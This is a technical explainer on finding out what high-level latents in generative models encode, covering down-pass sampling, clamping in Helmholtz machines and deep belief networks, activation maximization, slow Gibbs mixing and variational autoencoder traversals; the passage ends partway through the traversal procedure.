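# Generating from the top down to see what a high-level latent encodes

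## What it means to run a model from the top down

A generative model defines a probability distribution over data, such as images of handwritten digits, and can produce new examples from it. Some neural networks contain one, with connections that carry an image up into increasingly abstract internal variables and others that lead from those variables back down to an image. To find out what one of the abstract variables stands for, a researcher can fix its value, run the network downward and look at the resulting image.

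Researchers need a method like this because nobody labels the variables. Training adjusts a network's connections until it models its data well, and the variables in the upper layers take on whatever roles help it do that. A top-layer unit that is on for some digits and off for others might track slant, the presence of a closed loop, or something English has no word for.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, describes the same problem on a much larger scale. An AI system that learned the way the brain does would build up a huge store of unlabelled knowledge, from the usual colour of tyres to rules of thumb that no one has ever put into words. Byrnes warns against counting on people to interpret it. Some entries may be impossible to describe. There would also be millions of them, so studying one carefully would not help much, and they would keep changing as the system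 learned. A developer who kept pausing to inspect them might lose to a competitor who did not. Running a model downward mainly reduces the effort of inspecting a single entry, because a glance at a picture can replace much of the careful study, but it only works for entries that have something to do with how things look.

### Latents, encoders and decoders

A latent is an unobserved internal variable that a model infers from data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an object's shape, colour or style as typical examples. Here x stands for the data and z for the latents. The prior, p(z), is the distribution of the latents before the model has seen any data. It is usually simple, and a common choice is to draw each latent independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The decoder, p(x|z), is the top-down part of the model, which turns latents into data.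 To make a new example, the model draws z from the prior and then x from the decoder.

The posterior, p(z|x), is the distribution of the latents given one piece of data. Bayes' rule ties it to the prior and the decoder:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The denominator is hard to compute because it is the total probability of producing x, summed over every setting of the latents, and 500 on-off units have more than 10^150 settings. Networks therefore use a bottom-up encoder, which takes in x and outputs an approximate posterior, q(z|x), in a single pass. The approximation can be poor because a standard encoder produces only one bell-shaped peak per image, and Lai and colleagues point out that making the encoder deeper does not change this. If a scrawl could equally well be a 4 or a 9, and the two readings lie far apart among the latents, such an encoder cannot represent both.

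### The down-pass

High-level latents belong to models with several layers. Number the layers from the bottom, so that z1 sits just above the data and zL is at the top. The model is then a product of simple pieces:

p(x, z1, ..., zL) = p(zL) p(zL-1 | zL) ... p(z1 | z2) p(x | z1)

The first factor is the prior over the top layer, which depends on no other layer. Each later factor gives the distribution of one layer given the layer directly above it. Writing the product this way assumes that once z1 is fixed, the layers above it have no further effect on x, so a high-level latent can affect the picture only through the layers in between.

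A down-pass samples from the factors of the product in order, from left to right. *Learning multiple layers of representation* (Hinton, 2007) describes it for a network of binary units. The procedure starts by picking a random state, 1 (on) or 0 (off), for each unit at the top. For each unit in the next layer down, it adds up the weights on the connections from the units above that are on. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), converts this sum s into the probability that the unit turns on, so a sum of 0 gives one half and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. The procedure turns the unit on with that probability, and repeats these steps layer by layer down to the pixels. Statisticians call this ancestral sampling.

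Each layer samples randomly, so two runs from the same top-level state give different images. Comparing several of these images shows which features the top-level state fixes, which a single image can't show. If twenty runs all give a 7, but with different slants and stroke widths, then the top-level state fixes the digit, and the layers below determine the slant and width.

### What "encodes" can mean

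Someone who asks what a latent encodes may want to know any of the following:

- What data does the model produce when the latent has a given value? The answer is the distribution p(x|z).
- What data gives the latent that value? The answer is in p(z|x) or, for the network as it actually runs, in the encoder's approximation q(z|x).
- What does the rest of the system do with the latent? A classifier may read it, or a planner, or an estimate of how good a situation is. This is the latent's downstream use.

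We can answer the question about production directly from a down-pass, because its output is a sample from p(x|z). Answering the other two questions requires further assumptions, and a toy network from Hinton's 2007 review shows why.

The network has two hidden causes, an earthquake and a truck hitting the house, and one observable event, the house jumping. Each unit has a bias, a constant added to its input. Each cause has a bias of −10, so it is on in about one of every 22,000 samples. The house jumps with probability one half if exactly one cause is on, and almost never if neither is. Clamping the earthquake unit on means fixing it in the on state while sampling the rest of the model. The house then jumps in about half the samples.

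Inference works differently from top-down generation. If we know only that the house jumped, the probability of an earthquake is about one half. If we also know that a truck hit the house, that probability drops to about 1 in 11,000 by these figures, because the truck already accounts for the jump. This effect is called explaining away, and it doesn't show up in samples generated with the earthquake unit clamped.

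The gap widens if we change the truck's bias to −5, so that trucks hit the house about once in 150 draws. Clamping the earthquake unit on still makes the house jump about half the time, but the probability of an earthquake given a jumping house is now only about 0.7 percent, because a truck is a much more likely cause. Correct inference would therefore leave the earthquake unit off for more than 99 in 100 jumping houses, whereas anyone who went by the samples alone would name the unit "house jumps" and expect a jumping house to switch it on.

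The encoder can also add errors. In Hinton's network, a quick bottom-up pass treats the hidden units in a layer as independent, so it doesn't account for explaining away. With the original numbers, even if the pass gives each cause its correct probability of one half, it will infer both an earthquake and a truck a quarter of the time, which is very improbable, and neither another quarter of the time, which leaves the jump unexplained.

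Another difficulty is that clamping a unit below the top layer can give quite different samples from conditioning on it, even though the unit is on in both cases. Suppose "house jumps" is a hidden unit with a falling cup beneath it, and earthquakes also shake the house next door. Holding "house jumps" on during a down-pass doesn't affect the layers above, so the probability of an earthquake stays at 1 in 22,000 and the house next door almost always stays still. Conditioning on "house jumps" means first inferring what probably caused it. This raises the probability of an earthquake to one half, so the house next door often shakes too.

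A generated picture does sometimes carry information about what sets the latent. Lai and colleagues show that when a decoder is trained to minimize squared error, its best possible output for a given z is an average of the training images, each weighted by how likely the encoder is to send it to that z. The picture then summarizes the latent's inputs, but it can mislead. If the encoder sends two unrelated images to the same region, the decoder's best output there is a blur of the two and may resemble neither.

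Inferring how the rest of the system uses a latent from a generated picture requires a different kind of assumption, that the system relies on the features the picture shows. An example from Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, shows how this could fail. The position, size, shape and colour of a dog are good latents for explaining a set of dog pictures, but only some of them are good predictors of the label "dog". A decoder has to draw all four, but a classifier that reads the same latents could ignore position and colour. The pictures would look the same either way, so finding out which features the classifier uses requires changing the latent and observing how the classifier responds.

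### Perception as inverted generation

The idea behind these models is much older than neural networks. In the nineteenth century, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held that perception is a kind of unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. *Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) gives a modern version, in which the world generates an image and vision estimates the factors that generated it. This is hard because similar objects can produce different images, and different objects can produce similar ones. For example, a few fragments of a letter might be only fragments, or they might be parts of a B with something in front of it. If a black bar is visible across the gap, a B is more likely, because separate fragments would have to line up with the bar by accident. If the covering object would have to be invisible, separate fragments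 are more likely.

Checking every possible explanation of an image would take far too long, so Yuille and Kersten propose a strategy known as analysis by synthesis. Quick bottom-up cues, such as edges, suggest a few candidates, and a top-down generative model tests how well each one accounts for the image. In one of their illustrations, the edges suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars, and the procedure selects the F because it explains nearly all the features. In another, the cues suggest a face in the bark of a tree, but the procedure rejects the face because a model of what trees look like accounts for the same patch better.

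The same article cautions that Bayesian inference does not strictly require analysis by synthesis, and that strong bottom-up cues can determine the interpretation without any top-down check. People also make some categorical judgements too fast for such a check. So a system may contain a good generative model and still recognize many things without running it. Generated pictures may therefore not show how a latent is used downstream, because the pathway that draws them may have played no part in the decision.

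*Varieties of Helmholtz machine* (Dayan and Hinton, 1996) describes a learning network that uses top-down connections to model its input and bottom-up connections to invert that model. Ten years later, Hinton summarized the idea by saying that to recognize shapes, one should first learn to generate images. Part of the argument is that a label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits of information, far less than the 784-pixel image itself. A network that models the images can discover the variables behind them, and the labels are then needed only to fine-tune what it has learned.

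His reported results support this as a strategy. On the hardest version of a standard digit test, which gives the network no prior knowledge of the geometry of images, learning to model the digits first reduced the error rate to about 1.12 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the best published network trained on labels alone. But learning to generate digits was not necessary for recognizing them well. The lowest error rate he cites for any single method, 0.4 percent, came from a network that never learned to generate anything. It had geometry built into its connections and trained on distorted copies of the digits.

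Hinton's *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005) lists several attractions of a new learning method. One of them, a by-product of the network having a full generative model, is that one can generate an image from its high-level representations to see what they "have in mind". Hinton insists that he means "mind" literally. On his account, a mental state is the state of a hypothetical world in which the high-level representation would be a correct perception, and the generated image shows that world.

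This approach defines the content of a representation by what the model would generate from it, p(x|z). That is a definition, not an experimental finding, and it leaves out which images actually put the network in that state and how the state then affects the network's behaviour. A reader who accepts the definition can say that the generated image shows what the network is representing and still be unable to predict what the network will do.

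### The models, and why they mostly draw pictures

Helmholtz machines are the oldest of the model families that have provided evidence about what high-level latents encode. A deep belief network, the kind Hinton used in his digit experiments, has an associative memory in its top two layers and directed connections leading down from it to the image. A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together, with one layer of latents in the basic version and several in the hierarchical one. A predictive coding network uses the activity at each level to predict the activity at the level below, and sends the prediction errors back up. Other networks have no decoder, so researchers train one separately to turn their internal states into images.

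Most of the experiments use simple images, mainly because people can judge a picture at a glance. Anyone who can read digits can see whether a sample is a 7, and can check a page of a hundred samples in perhaps a minute. People can't judge a latent that governs the timing of a movement as quickly. Small, clean datasets were also the field's standard benchmarks, and Hinton calls the classification of isolated, normalized shapes one of the paradigm tasks for neural networks. With artificial images, whoever made them also knows the position, size and rotation used for each one, and can compare the latents with those values.

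The findings may not extend to more complex images. Yuille and Kersten warned in 2006 that vision algorithms that work on artificial stimuli almost never carry over to natural images. For example, many programs that recover depth from pairs of random-dot patterns give terrible results on natural images. Their warning concerns vision algorithms, not methods for interpreting latents. Still, a street scene has hundreds of causes that could explain one another away, while a digit on a blank background has few. A latent whose samples are easy to read in a model of digits may be much harder to read in a model of street scenes.

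## Sampling with a top unit held fixed: Helmholtz machines and deep belief networks

A Helmholtz machine has recognition weights for its encoder and generative weights for its decoder. *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) showed how to train both sets without labels by alternating between two phases. In each phase, one set of weights drives the units and the other set learns.

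### The wake phase and the sleep phase

The wake phase starts from a training image. The recognition weights set the hidden layers one after another from the bottom up, picking each unit's state at random as in a down-pass. Once every hidden unit has a state, the generative weights learn to reproduce each layer from the one above it. For a unit k and a unit j in the layer below, the weight from k to j changes by

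Δw_kj = ε s_k (s_j − p_j)

Here s_k and s_j are the states of the two units (1 or 0), ε is a small learning rate, and p_j is the probability that the generative weights would have turned j on, given the layer above. Suppose k is on and p_j is 0.7. If j is on, the weight rises by 0.3ε, and if j is off, it falls by 0.7ε. These changes cancel out when j is on in 70 percent of such cases, so the weight stops drifting once the prediction matches the frequency. If k is off, the weight doesn't change. A rule that changes a weight in proportion to the difference between an actual state and a predicted one is called a delta rule.

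The sleep phase starts from the top. The network does a down-pass with its generative weights, and the result is an image that Hinton and colleagues call a fantasy. Since the network has just produced the fantasy from known hidden states, those states can serve as the correct answers, and the recognition weights learn to recover them:

Δw_jk = ε s_j (s_k − q_k)

This is the same rule in the other direction. Here q_k is the probability that unit k turns on under the recognition weights, given the layer below.

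A fantasy is an unbiased sample from the generative model, produced in a single pass. Dayan and Hinton count this among the Helmholtz machine's advantages over the older Boltzmann machine, in which connections run both ways and sampling takes many rounds of updates.

The sleep phase also gives some reason to expect that the features a top unit produces will match the features that turn it on. If a top unit adds a loop to the fantasies whenever it is on, the recognition weights learn to turn it on for fantasies with loops. Hinton and colleagues point out a drawback of learning from fantasies instead of data, which is that the recognition weights ought to recover the causes of the training images, and early in learning the fantasies have quite a different distribution. The mismatch can matter later too. If a trained network never generates a 7 with a crossbar, the sleep phase has never trained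 the recognition weights on one, and we can't learn from the fantasies which top units a real crossed 7 would turn on.

The sleep phase also minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the wrong direction. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which comes first. Dayan and Hinton explain that the sleep phase minimizes the divergence from the true posterior to the encoder's distribution, while the overall objective requires the reverse. For the jumping house in Hinton's toy network, the sleep phase trains the encoder to give each cause a probability of one half, so it infers both or neither half the time. Minimizing the divergence in the other direction would make the encoder settle on one cause, say the earthquake, and infer it every time, which ignores the truck but at least gives a possible explanation. *Generative Flow Networks*,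 a 2025 work that restates the algorithm in modern terms, adds that wake-sleep is not guaranteed to reach even a local maximum of the likelihood, the probability the model gives to the training data.

The wake phase partly makes up for this. Among generative models that fit the data equally well, it favours those whose true posterior has nearly independent units within each layer, because the encoder can match such a posterior. Training a Helmholtz machine therefore selects latents that are easy to infer in one bottom-up pass, as well as ones that describe the data well. This makes it more likely that a unit's samples and its inputs agree.

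### Fantasies of handwritten digits

In the 1995 article, Hinton and colleagues tested the algorithm on handwritten digits, reduced to 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images. They trained ten separate networks, one for each digit, on 700 examples apiece. Each network had 64 input units, two hidden layers of 16 units, and 4 units at the top. After 500 sweeps through the examples, they printed 24 fantasies from each network beside 24 real digits of the same class. They judged that the fantasies looked very similar to the real digits and captured the variation within each class quite well.

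They also used the networks to classify new images. They calculated how many bits each network would need to describe an image by giving the states of its hidden units and then the pixels. An event with probability p takes −log2 p bits to describe, so a network that assigns an image a high probability can describe it briefly. Assigning each image to the network with the shortest description gave an error rate of 4.8 percent. Matching each image to its nearest training example gave 6.7 percent, and a single network trained on the labels gave 5.6 percent at best, even though they had used the test data to choose its settings. The average description took 33.8 bits, including 3.3 bits to identify the network, compared with 59.0 bits for a code based only on how often each pixel was on.

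These results are good evidence that each network had a decent model of its digit. They are little evidence of what any particular latent encodes, because each set of 24 fantasies held only the choice of network fixed and let the four top units vary freely. Hinton and colleagues also trained one larger network on all ten digits. A top-level latent in that network could have come to represent the digit's class, but the result they reported was the network's compression, an average of 37.3 bits per digit.

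### Vertical and horizontal bars

The same article includes a smaller experiment on 4 by 4 pixel images generated by a known process. A top-level variable sets the orientation to vertical or horizontal, and the next level determines separately whether each of the four possible bars in that orientation appears. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, 8 units in the first hidden layer and a single top unit on two million of these images. The distribution of its fantasies almost exactly matched the true distribution. In the trained network, each of the 8 hidden units draws one bar, and the top unit sets the orientation.

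Suppose we didn't know this and wanted to find out what the top unit encodes. We could clamp it on, generate a few thousand images, average them, and then do the same with it off. Say each bar of the chosen orientation appears with probability 0.2. Every pixel lies in exactly one column and one row, so it is on 20 percent of the time whether the unit is set to vertical or horizontal. The two averages are the same flat grey, and comparing them would lead us to conclude wrongly that the top unit does nothing.

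Single samples do much better, because an image with one, two or three bars shows the orientation at once. But all four bars are absent with probability 0.8^4, or about 41 percent, and a blank image looks the same under both settings. So does a completely filled image, but its probability is only 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent. A single sample is therefore uninformative about 41 percent of the time, while five samples are all uninformative only about 1 percent of the time. Hinton and colleagues left the ambiguous all-white images out of the samples they printed.

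The orientation also shows up in pairwise pixel statistics. With the top unit set to vertical, two pixels in the same column are always on or off together, so both are on in 20 percent of images. With the unit set to horizontal, they belong to different bars, and both are on in only 4 percent. The top unit controls which pixels go together, and averaging each pixel separately discards that information.

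Clamping one of the bar units in the middle layer leaves the layer above unchanged. If we hold the unit for the first column on, the top unit is still set to horizontal half the time, and at least one horizontal bar appears in 59 percent of those cases. About 30 percent of the images therefore contain a vertical bar crossed by at least one horizontal bar, which the correct model never produces when no unit is clamped.

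In the bars experiment, correct samples show that a network has learned the right distribution, but no number of them can show how it produces that distribution, or whether it has a unit for each bar. To get a solution that was easy to interpret, Hinton and colleagues required the generative weights into the pixels to be positive, so a hidden unit could turn pixels on but not off. Without this requirement, the algorithm found networks that produced the correct distribution "in a much more complicated way" and needed more units in the second hidden layer. For example, one unit might switch on two columns while another, with negative weights, erases one of them. The finished images would be the same as those from a network with one unit per bar.

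### Deep belief networks: sampling with a label clamped

The top units of a Helmholtz machine are independent of one another in the generative model, so a down-pass is easy to start, but the top layer can't represent correlations between its units. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, replaced the independent top layer with an associative memory made of two layers. Their network had 784 pixels, then two layers of 500 units, then 2,000 units at the top. Ten label units, one for each digit class, also connected to the top layer.

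The memory is a restricted Boltzmann machine. Its connections run both ways with the same weight, and no connection joins two units in the same layer. If v stands for the states of the lower layer (the 500 units and the labels) and h for the states of the 2,000 top units, the probability of a joint state is

P(v, h) = exp(Σ b_i v_i + Σ c_j h_j + Σ v_i W_ij h_j) / Z

where b and c are biases, W holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z would mean summing over every joint state, so nobody can sample from P directly. But once v is fixed, the units in h are independent, and each turns on with a probability given by the logistic function of its input. The same holds for the lower layer once h is fixed, except that exactly one of the ten labels is on at a time. Updating the two layers in turn is called alternating Gibbs sampling. Run for long enough, it gives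 samples from P whatever state it started from.

To see images of, say, a 3, Hinton and colleagues did the following:

1. They turned on the label unit for 3 and held it on.
2. They updated the 2,000 top units given the 500 units and the label, then the 500 units given the top units, and repeated this for 1,000 iterations.
3. They used the resulting state of the 500 units for a single down-pass through the directed connections to the pixels.
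4. They returned to the memory and ran another 1,000 iterations before taking the next sample.

They printed ten samples for each of the ten labels. Because a label's meaning is fixed in advance, this was mainly a check that clamping works, rather than a discovery about a latent. The differences between images with the same label were more useful, because they show which features of, for example, a handwritten 3 the label leaves open.

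In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues watched the memory approach equilibrium. They used an up-pass to turn an image of random noise, with each pixel on with probability one half, into a starting state. Then they ran the memory with a label clamped and did a down-pass every 20 iterations to turn its successive states into a row of pictures. They describe these pictures as showing what the memory has in mind.

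When the early pictures in such a row are produced, the memory still carries traces of the noise it started from, so they are not samples from the model's distribution for that label. These traces can take a long time to disappear. *Explanation of the digit movies*, a web page that accompanies the 2006 article, describes runs of 300 iterations from random top-level states and reports that 300 is not quite enough for the model always to find the right "free energy ravine", the region of probable states that belongs to the clamped label. Someone who clamps a latent and stops too early may therefore see images that depend more on the starting state than on the latent.

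The runs of 1,000 iterations were a fairly demanding test, because training had used only short ones. After training the layers one at a time, Hinton and colleagues adjusted all the weights with a modified form of wake-sleep. In its sleep phase, the memory starts from a state inferred from a real image and runs for only 3 to 10 iterations before the down-pass. This keeps the fantasies close to real data, which reduces the drawback noted in 1995 and also helps with the problem of encoders that average over several explanations.

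Some models produce bad images at that point. *Explanation of the face movies* describes a similar network that Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Simon Osindero and Geoffrey Hinton trained on 120,000 patches cut from photographs of 40 people's faces. Some of its samples look nothing like faces. The page explains why training can leave such samples in place. If three-quarters of the images a model generates are rubbish, the real faces share the remaining quarter of the probability, so each gets a quarter of what it could have had. This adds only log2 4, or 2 bits, to the description of each image, whereas even an 8 by 8 digit took about 34 bits to describe in the 1995 experiment. A strange picture from a clamped latent may therefore show only where the model wastes probability, and perhaps no real image ever puts the network into that state.

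### Clamping a single hidden unit

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues studied hidden units, whose meaning nobody had chosen, instead of labels. They trained deep belief networks with three hidden layers on two datasets. One contained 2.5 million images of digits, 28 by 28 pixels, made by stretching and bending handwritten ones. The other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, 12 by 12 pixels.

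To study a unit in a given layer, they removed all the layers above it. The unit's layer and the one below it then formed the associative memory of a smaller deep belief network. They clamped the unit on, left every other unit free, started the memory from a random state, and did a down-pass every 100 iterations. This avoids the crossed bars of the earlier example because the memory's connections run both ways, which lets the other units adjust to the clamped one. The samples therefore come from the distribution of images given that the unit is on. However, this is the smaller network's distribution, so combinations of features that the removed layers would have made unlikely can still appear.

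For the natural image patches, the samples from any one unit all showed roughly the same pattern. For the digits, Erhan and colleagues found one or two modes per unit, meaning that the samples fell into one or two groups of similar images. The average of a unit's samples looked like either a digit or two digits superimposed. A superimposed average is a poor guide to the unit, since it resembles neither group and the model may never produce anything like it. It is still more informative than the flat grey average of the bars, because someone who recognizes the two digits can guess that the unit has two modes.

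It is harder to tell what the unit contributes to the samples, because the network generates an entire digit each time and hundreds of other units also affect the result. If clamping a unit gives 4s and 9s, the unit might represent either of those digits, or a vertical stroke on the right that both contain, with the other units supplying the rest. Erhan and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and compared that method with one meant to isolate the unit's contribution.

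### Activation maximization

Activation maximization starts from the encoder's side. It looks for the input image that gives a unit the largest possible activation, here the total input to the unit before the logistic function. In symbols, it seeks

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ||x|| = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and the constraint fixes the overall size of the pixel values, since otherwise making the image more intense could raise the activation without limit. Erhan and colleagues set each pixel to a random value between 0 and 1, calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, and moved all the pixels a little in the direction that raised it. They rescaled the image to the average size of a training image and repeated the step until the activation stopped rising by much.

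A search like this can get stuck in a local maximum, so they ran it from nine random starting images for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels. The patterns were also fairly specific. When they fed the best image for each unit to the whole set of units, it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

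Samples from a clamped unit looked like whole digits or plausible patches, while the maximized inputs looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, but they regard the methods as complementary. A viewer of the samples has to work out which feature they share, whereas a viewer of a maximized input sees the feature and has to work out which examples would contain it.

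Bayes' rule explains much of the difference. Sampling favours images with a high p(x | on), whereas activation maximization favours images with a high p(on | x). Since p(on | x) = p(x | on) p(on) / p(x), it can be high even for images that hardly ever occur. Suppose a unit is on in 10 percent of cases. An ordinary 7 has probability 0.001 when the unit is on and 0.0002 overall, so the unit has a 50 percent chance of being on given that image. An isolated stroke has probability 10^−9 when the unit is on and just over 10^−10 overall, which gives a 99 percent chance. Sampling would draw the 7 a million times as often as the stroke, but activation maximization would pick the stroke. Erhan and colleagues show that the two methods agree when a unit's samples are concentrated tightly enough around one image, compared with the model's images in general.

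Samples and maximized inputs can't replace each other, because samples show what the model produces when the latent has a given value, while maximized inputs show what drives the encoder. A maximized input also needn't be a possible image. Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the range found in real images, because keeping them inside it gave worse pictures.

Activation maximization works on more kinds of network than sampling does, as it needs only a way to calculate how the activation changes with the input. Erhan and colleagues applied it to stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted images and have no associative memory to sample from. They also say that one can no longer sample from a deep belief network once further training on labels has changed its weights, so they made their comparisons before that step. Samples from the earlier network may therefore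 not show what a unit does in the finished classifier.

Erhan and colleagues also tried a third method, which draws a unit as a weighted sum of the patterns that the units below it respond to. Lee, Grosse and colleagues used it in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), on a network that shares its weights across all positions in an image, which lets it handle pictures of 200 by 200 pixels. Many of its second-layer units responded to contours, corners and angles. The method takes little computation, but it ignores the nonlinear steps between layers. In Erhan and colleagues' comparison on digits, it seemed to recover only parts of the features that activation maximization found, though they judged this by eye, without an objective measure.

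Both main methods broke down when Erhan and colleagues moved from 12 by 12 pixel patches to 20 by 20. Activation maximization no longer converged on a single best image. Samples from a clamped unit fell into many modes, and their average was no longer interpretable. Erhan and colleagues suspected that their earlier success depended on how simple the digits and small patches were, and they doubted that a unit in a model of much larger images would have any simple description. They hoped that convolutional networks like the one Lee and colleagues built would help. Looking at individual samples still makes sense when a unit has many modes, but only if the sampler visits those modes.

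### Slow mixing

A chain of Gibbs updates moves through the possible states in small steps, because each layer's new state depends on the current state of the other. Suppose a clamped unit is compatible with two very different groups of images. To get from one group to the other, the chain has to pass through intermediate states to which the model assigns low probability, so it may stay in the first group for thousands of iterations. Statisticians call this slow mixing. It tends to make a latent look simpler than it is, because the samples all look reasonable and give no sign that a second group exists.

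Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measure the effect with the relaxation time, which describes how long a chain's starting state continues to influence it:

t = 1 / (1 − λ2)

Here λ2 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between states. The relaxation time is 10 iterations when λ2 is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Sekimoto and Yasuda trained a machine with 10 visible units, small enough to compare its estimates with exact values. As training went on, λ2 approached one, the estimates used for learning grew less accurate, and the model got worse.

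Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, similarly describe mixing that is fast at the start of training and slows down as the model learns, with sharp peaks in mixing time whenever the model picks up a new mode. This complicates interpretation because the model becomes harder to sample as it learns the structure worth studying.

The problem is worse when the data form separate clusters. According to Béreux and colleagues, increasing the number of sampling steps is enough to get good models of the full set of handwritten digits, which forms one fairly compact cloud. It is harder to model a set of only 0s and 1s, which splits into separate clusters, or human genomes, where related individuals form distinct groups. They write that getting new independent samples for data like these would take an impractically large number of steps.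 Clamping can create the same situation. If a model of all ten digits has a unit that is on only for 0s and 1s, holding that unit on leaves two distant clusters with none of the other digits in between.

No sampler is likely to be fast for every model, because sampling from a restricted Boltzmann machine with negative weights can be NP-hard. Alternating Gibbs sampling can take exponentially long to mix in such models. Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines*, proved that it mixes quickly when no bias is negative and every nonzero weight is above some positive constant. The number of steps then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of units, however strong the weights are. This result doesn't cover models of digits, because if no weight or bias is negative, every pixel is on at least half the time, whereas most of a digit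 image is background.

### How many samples are enough

Even a perfect sampler can miss a mode that accounts for a share p of a latent's samples. The probability that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.05, ten samples miss the mode with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 59 samples.

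| Share of the mode | Chance that ten samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 11 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

By the same formula, a row of ten images, the number printed for each label in 2006, reliably shows only modes with a share of about 26 percent or more. With the 24 fantasies per digit from 1995, that threshold falls to about 12 percent. Either sample is large enough to judge whether a model draws decent digits, but too small to support the claim that a unit stands for only one thing.

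Slow mixing makes these figures worse, because they assume independent samples. Suppose a chain that enters the 5 percent mode stays there for 10,000 iterations on average. To spend only 5 percent of its time there, it has to stay away for an average of 190,000 iterations between visits. A run of 10,000 iterations that begins in the common mode then has about a 95 percent chance of never leaving it. Ten samples taken 1,000 iterations apart would therefore provide little more evidence about the rare mode than one sample.

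Varied samples can still misrepresent the training data. *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning* (2017) reports an experiment that generated digits from different layers of a deep network and used a classifier with a 1.6 percent error rate to count how often each digit appeared. Samples that started from shallow layers were richly varied, but their class frequencies differed considerably from those of the training data. Samples from the tenth layer looked stereotyped, and their frequencies also differed from the training data's. Such a count is a useful check on a freely running model because its frequencies can be compared with the training data's, but there are no known correct frequencies for samples generated with a hidden unit clamped.

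A researcher can test for poor mixing by starting several chains from very different states with the same unit clamped. If the chains produce different kinds of images after a long run, they haven't mixed. If they produce similar kinds, that is some evidence of mixing, though they may all have missed the same mode.

### Better samplers

Most attempts to speed up mixing give the chain an easier route between modes. Parallel tempering runs copies of a model at different temperatures. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so the hot copies move more freely, and occasional swaps of state between copies can carry the cold copy into a new mode. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) tests this approach on restricted Boltzmann machines by starting every sampler inside the most likely mode and checking whether it gets out. The tempered sampler handled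 the many local traps best. But the reference samples came from ordinary Gibbs sampling, so the comparison couldn't reveal a mode that Gibbs sampling had missed.

*Deep Tempering* (Desjardins, Luo and colleagues, 2014) found that Gibbs sampling in the deeper layers of a deep belief network moves between modes much more easily than sampling near the data. This supports the 2006 procedure, which does all its Gibbs sampling in the top two layers. Desjardins and colleagues stacked extra machines on top of the one they wanted to sample and let neighbouring machines swap states. A state can move only one level per step this way, so Sekimoto and Yasuda designed a step that goes all the way up the stack and back down. In tests on six small datasets, their method moved between clusters more often than either earlier method, and its dependence on the starting point faded faster on the four where they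 could measure this. Their largest dataset had 65 visible units, compared with 784 pixels for a standard digit image.

Béreux and colleagues instead save the model's weights at several stages of training and swap states between the saved copies, since the early copies mix easily and the modes separate gradually from one stage to the next. They report that this beats both ordinary parallel tempering and a method based on stacked machines.

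A better sampler can also make the pictures worse. Béreux and colleagues explain that a model trained with very short chains may learn to produce good images after a short run from a particular kind of starting state, even though its weights define a distribution quite different from that of the data. Running the chain to equilibrium then produces poor images. The good images depend on the length of the run and the starting state as well as on the weights, so they are not samples from p(x|z) even when a latent is clamped. Béreux and colleagues conclude that learning about data from a machine's weights requires a machine whose chains mixed properly during training.

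## Changing one latent at a time in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder's prior is simple enough to sample directly, which avoids the slow mixing of a restricted Boltzmann machine. Its latents are also continuous, so a researcher can change one in small steps, rather than just switching it on or off, and watch how the image changes. A latent traversal is a row of images that shows these steps while the other latents stay fixed.

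### What training rewards

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, train the encoder and the decoder together. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent. The model draws a noise value ε from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1), sets z = μ + σε, and decodes the result. Training maximizes

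L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the encoder's draws of z. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, here a standard normal distribution for each latent. It is a sum with one part per latent:

KL_i = ½(μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i²)

The KL penalty is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero penalty and carries no information. One with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 has a penalty of 2.25 nats. The model therefore learns to use a latent only when doing so improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty.

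L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x), and the gap between them is the divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. A Helmholtz machine's overall objective requires the divergence in this direction, but its sleep phase uses the reverse direction. The encoder is also trained on real images instead of fantasies. However, the decoder is trained only on points near those the encoder produces, and a traversal can leave that region.

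### How to make a traversal

1. Pick a starting point, which gives every latent a value.
2. Pick one latent to vary.
3. Choose a range and a step size.
4. Set the latent to each value in turn, leave the others alone, and decode.

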